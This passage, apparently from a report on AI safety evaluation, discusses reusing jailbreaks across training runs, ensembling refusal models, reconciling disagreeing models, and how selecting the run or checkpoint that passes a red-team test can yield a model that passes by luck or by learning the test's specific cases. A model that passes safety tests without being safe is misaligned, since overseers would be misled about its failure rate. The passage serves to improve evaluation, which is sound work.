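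Saving computing time is therefore a poor reason to reuse an old refusal score. Saving people's time is a better reason, since expert red-teaming and trials with human participants can take weeks. A developer can save some of that time by starting with the jailbreaks that worked on the earlier run, because most of them will probably work on the new run too. The red team can then spend its time looking for weak points that the earlier run didn't have.

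If the new weights fail, the earlier run's pass doesn't excuse them. It only shows that the recipe can produce a model that passes.

### Combining models or making them agree

A developer with two trained models could deploy both and answer a request only if neither refuses it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, about 22% of jailbreaks worked reliably against a given model, compared with 13% against both of two models from separate pretraining runs and 16% against both of two models that shared a base model. Using two models would block some attacks, but more than half of the reliable ones would still work. It would also roughly double the computation needed for each answer and block every harmless request that either model refuses. Ensembles of reward models have the same limitation, because averaging can't remove errors that all the members share.

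Another approach is to change the models' predictions until they agree. Haghighat and colleagues build on a simple observation by Roth and colleagues (2023): if two models give clearly different probabilities across a whole group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong about that group, and data with known outcomes can show which. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turn this into a procedure. It finds the two models that disagree most and collects the cases in which one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It then identifies the model that is less accurate on those cases and shifts its predictions by

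*z* = λ(*y* − *f*) + (1 − λ)(*c* − *f*).

Here *f* is that model's average prediction for these cases, *y* is the average true outcome, *c* is the average prediction of all the models, and λ sets how much weight the true outcomes get. The procedure keeps the shift only if it reduces the model's error, applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction, and moves on to the next pair.

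Haghighat and colleagues tested this on four datasets about people's income, criminal records and travel, using the 25 best models for each. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than 5 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 90.5% to 99.8%, while accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to the models' average prediction.

These models each output one probability for a yes-or-no question, whereas a language model writes text, so the method could apply more easily to a filter that estimates whether a request is harmful. The method also can't correct an error that all the models make, because they don't disagree about it. Haghighat and colleagues address shared errors separately by comparing each prediction with the true outcomes of similar cases, but this step alone reduced accuracy on all four datasets.

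Agreement isn't the goal for refusals, because two models that both help with a harmful request also agree. When developers know that a model should refuse a prompt, a disagreement means that one of the models failed. They can add such prompts to the safety data, but training on them produces new weights, which they then have to test.

### Choosing the safest run

If several runs are equally accurate, a developer could release the one with the best safety score. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and it works if the runs really differ in safety. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, the best of ten would on average be about 5 points better than the recipe's average, provided the test measured each run precisely.

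If the runs don't differ, the same procedure only selects a lucky result. Suppose ten runs each fail on 2% of prompts, and the failures are independent. The chance that a given run passes 200 prompts without a failure is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 16%.

If every run fails on 2% of prompts and failures are independent, a developer who tests 50 runs on 200 prompts each has about a 59% chance of seeing at least one run with no failures. The developer would release that run, but it would still fail on 2% of prompts. The reported result would also be misleading, because 200 passes without a failure would normally justify an upper 95% bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, which is below the true rate.

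Disagreement between runs makes this problem worse. If all ten runs failed on exactly the same prompts, they would all get the same result on a set of 200, and the chance of a clean result would stay at 1.8%. Because each run fails on different prompts, the chance that at least one gets a clean result rises to 16%.

How much of a leading run's advantage is real, rather than luck, depends on the model and the test. Almost none of the advantage was real among Jordan's image classifiers. Chang and colleagues' refusal models differed more from one another. With thousands of prompts and 20 answers to each, most of a leading run's advantage would be real. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, roughly 40% of it would be luck.

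Selection can also happen within a single run. If developers test successive checkpoints until one passes, the released model is certain to have passed, whether or not it is safe. It may have learned to handle the particular cases in the test, or it may have passed by chance and be as likely to fail on similar prompts as the checkpoints they rejected. Letting red-teamers invent new attacks in each round makes it harder for a model to pass by learning specific cases. But if training continues until they find nothing, developers are still selecting the model because those red-teamers failed to break it.

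The remedy is to test the selected run on new prompts that weren't used in training or in choosing the model. If the run's true failure rate is 2%, 200 new prompts have a 98% chance of exposing at least one failure. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 new prompts without a failure. The new prompts should include kinds of attack that the first test didn't cover, since rewording the old prompts would favour a model that had learned to handle them. If the model fails and the developer uses the result to choose another run or to continue training, the next candidate needs another set of new prompts.
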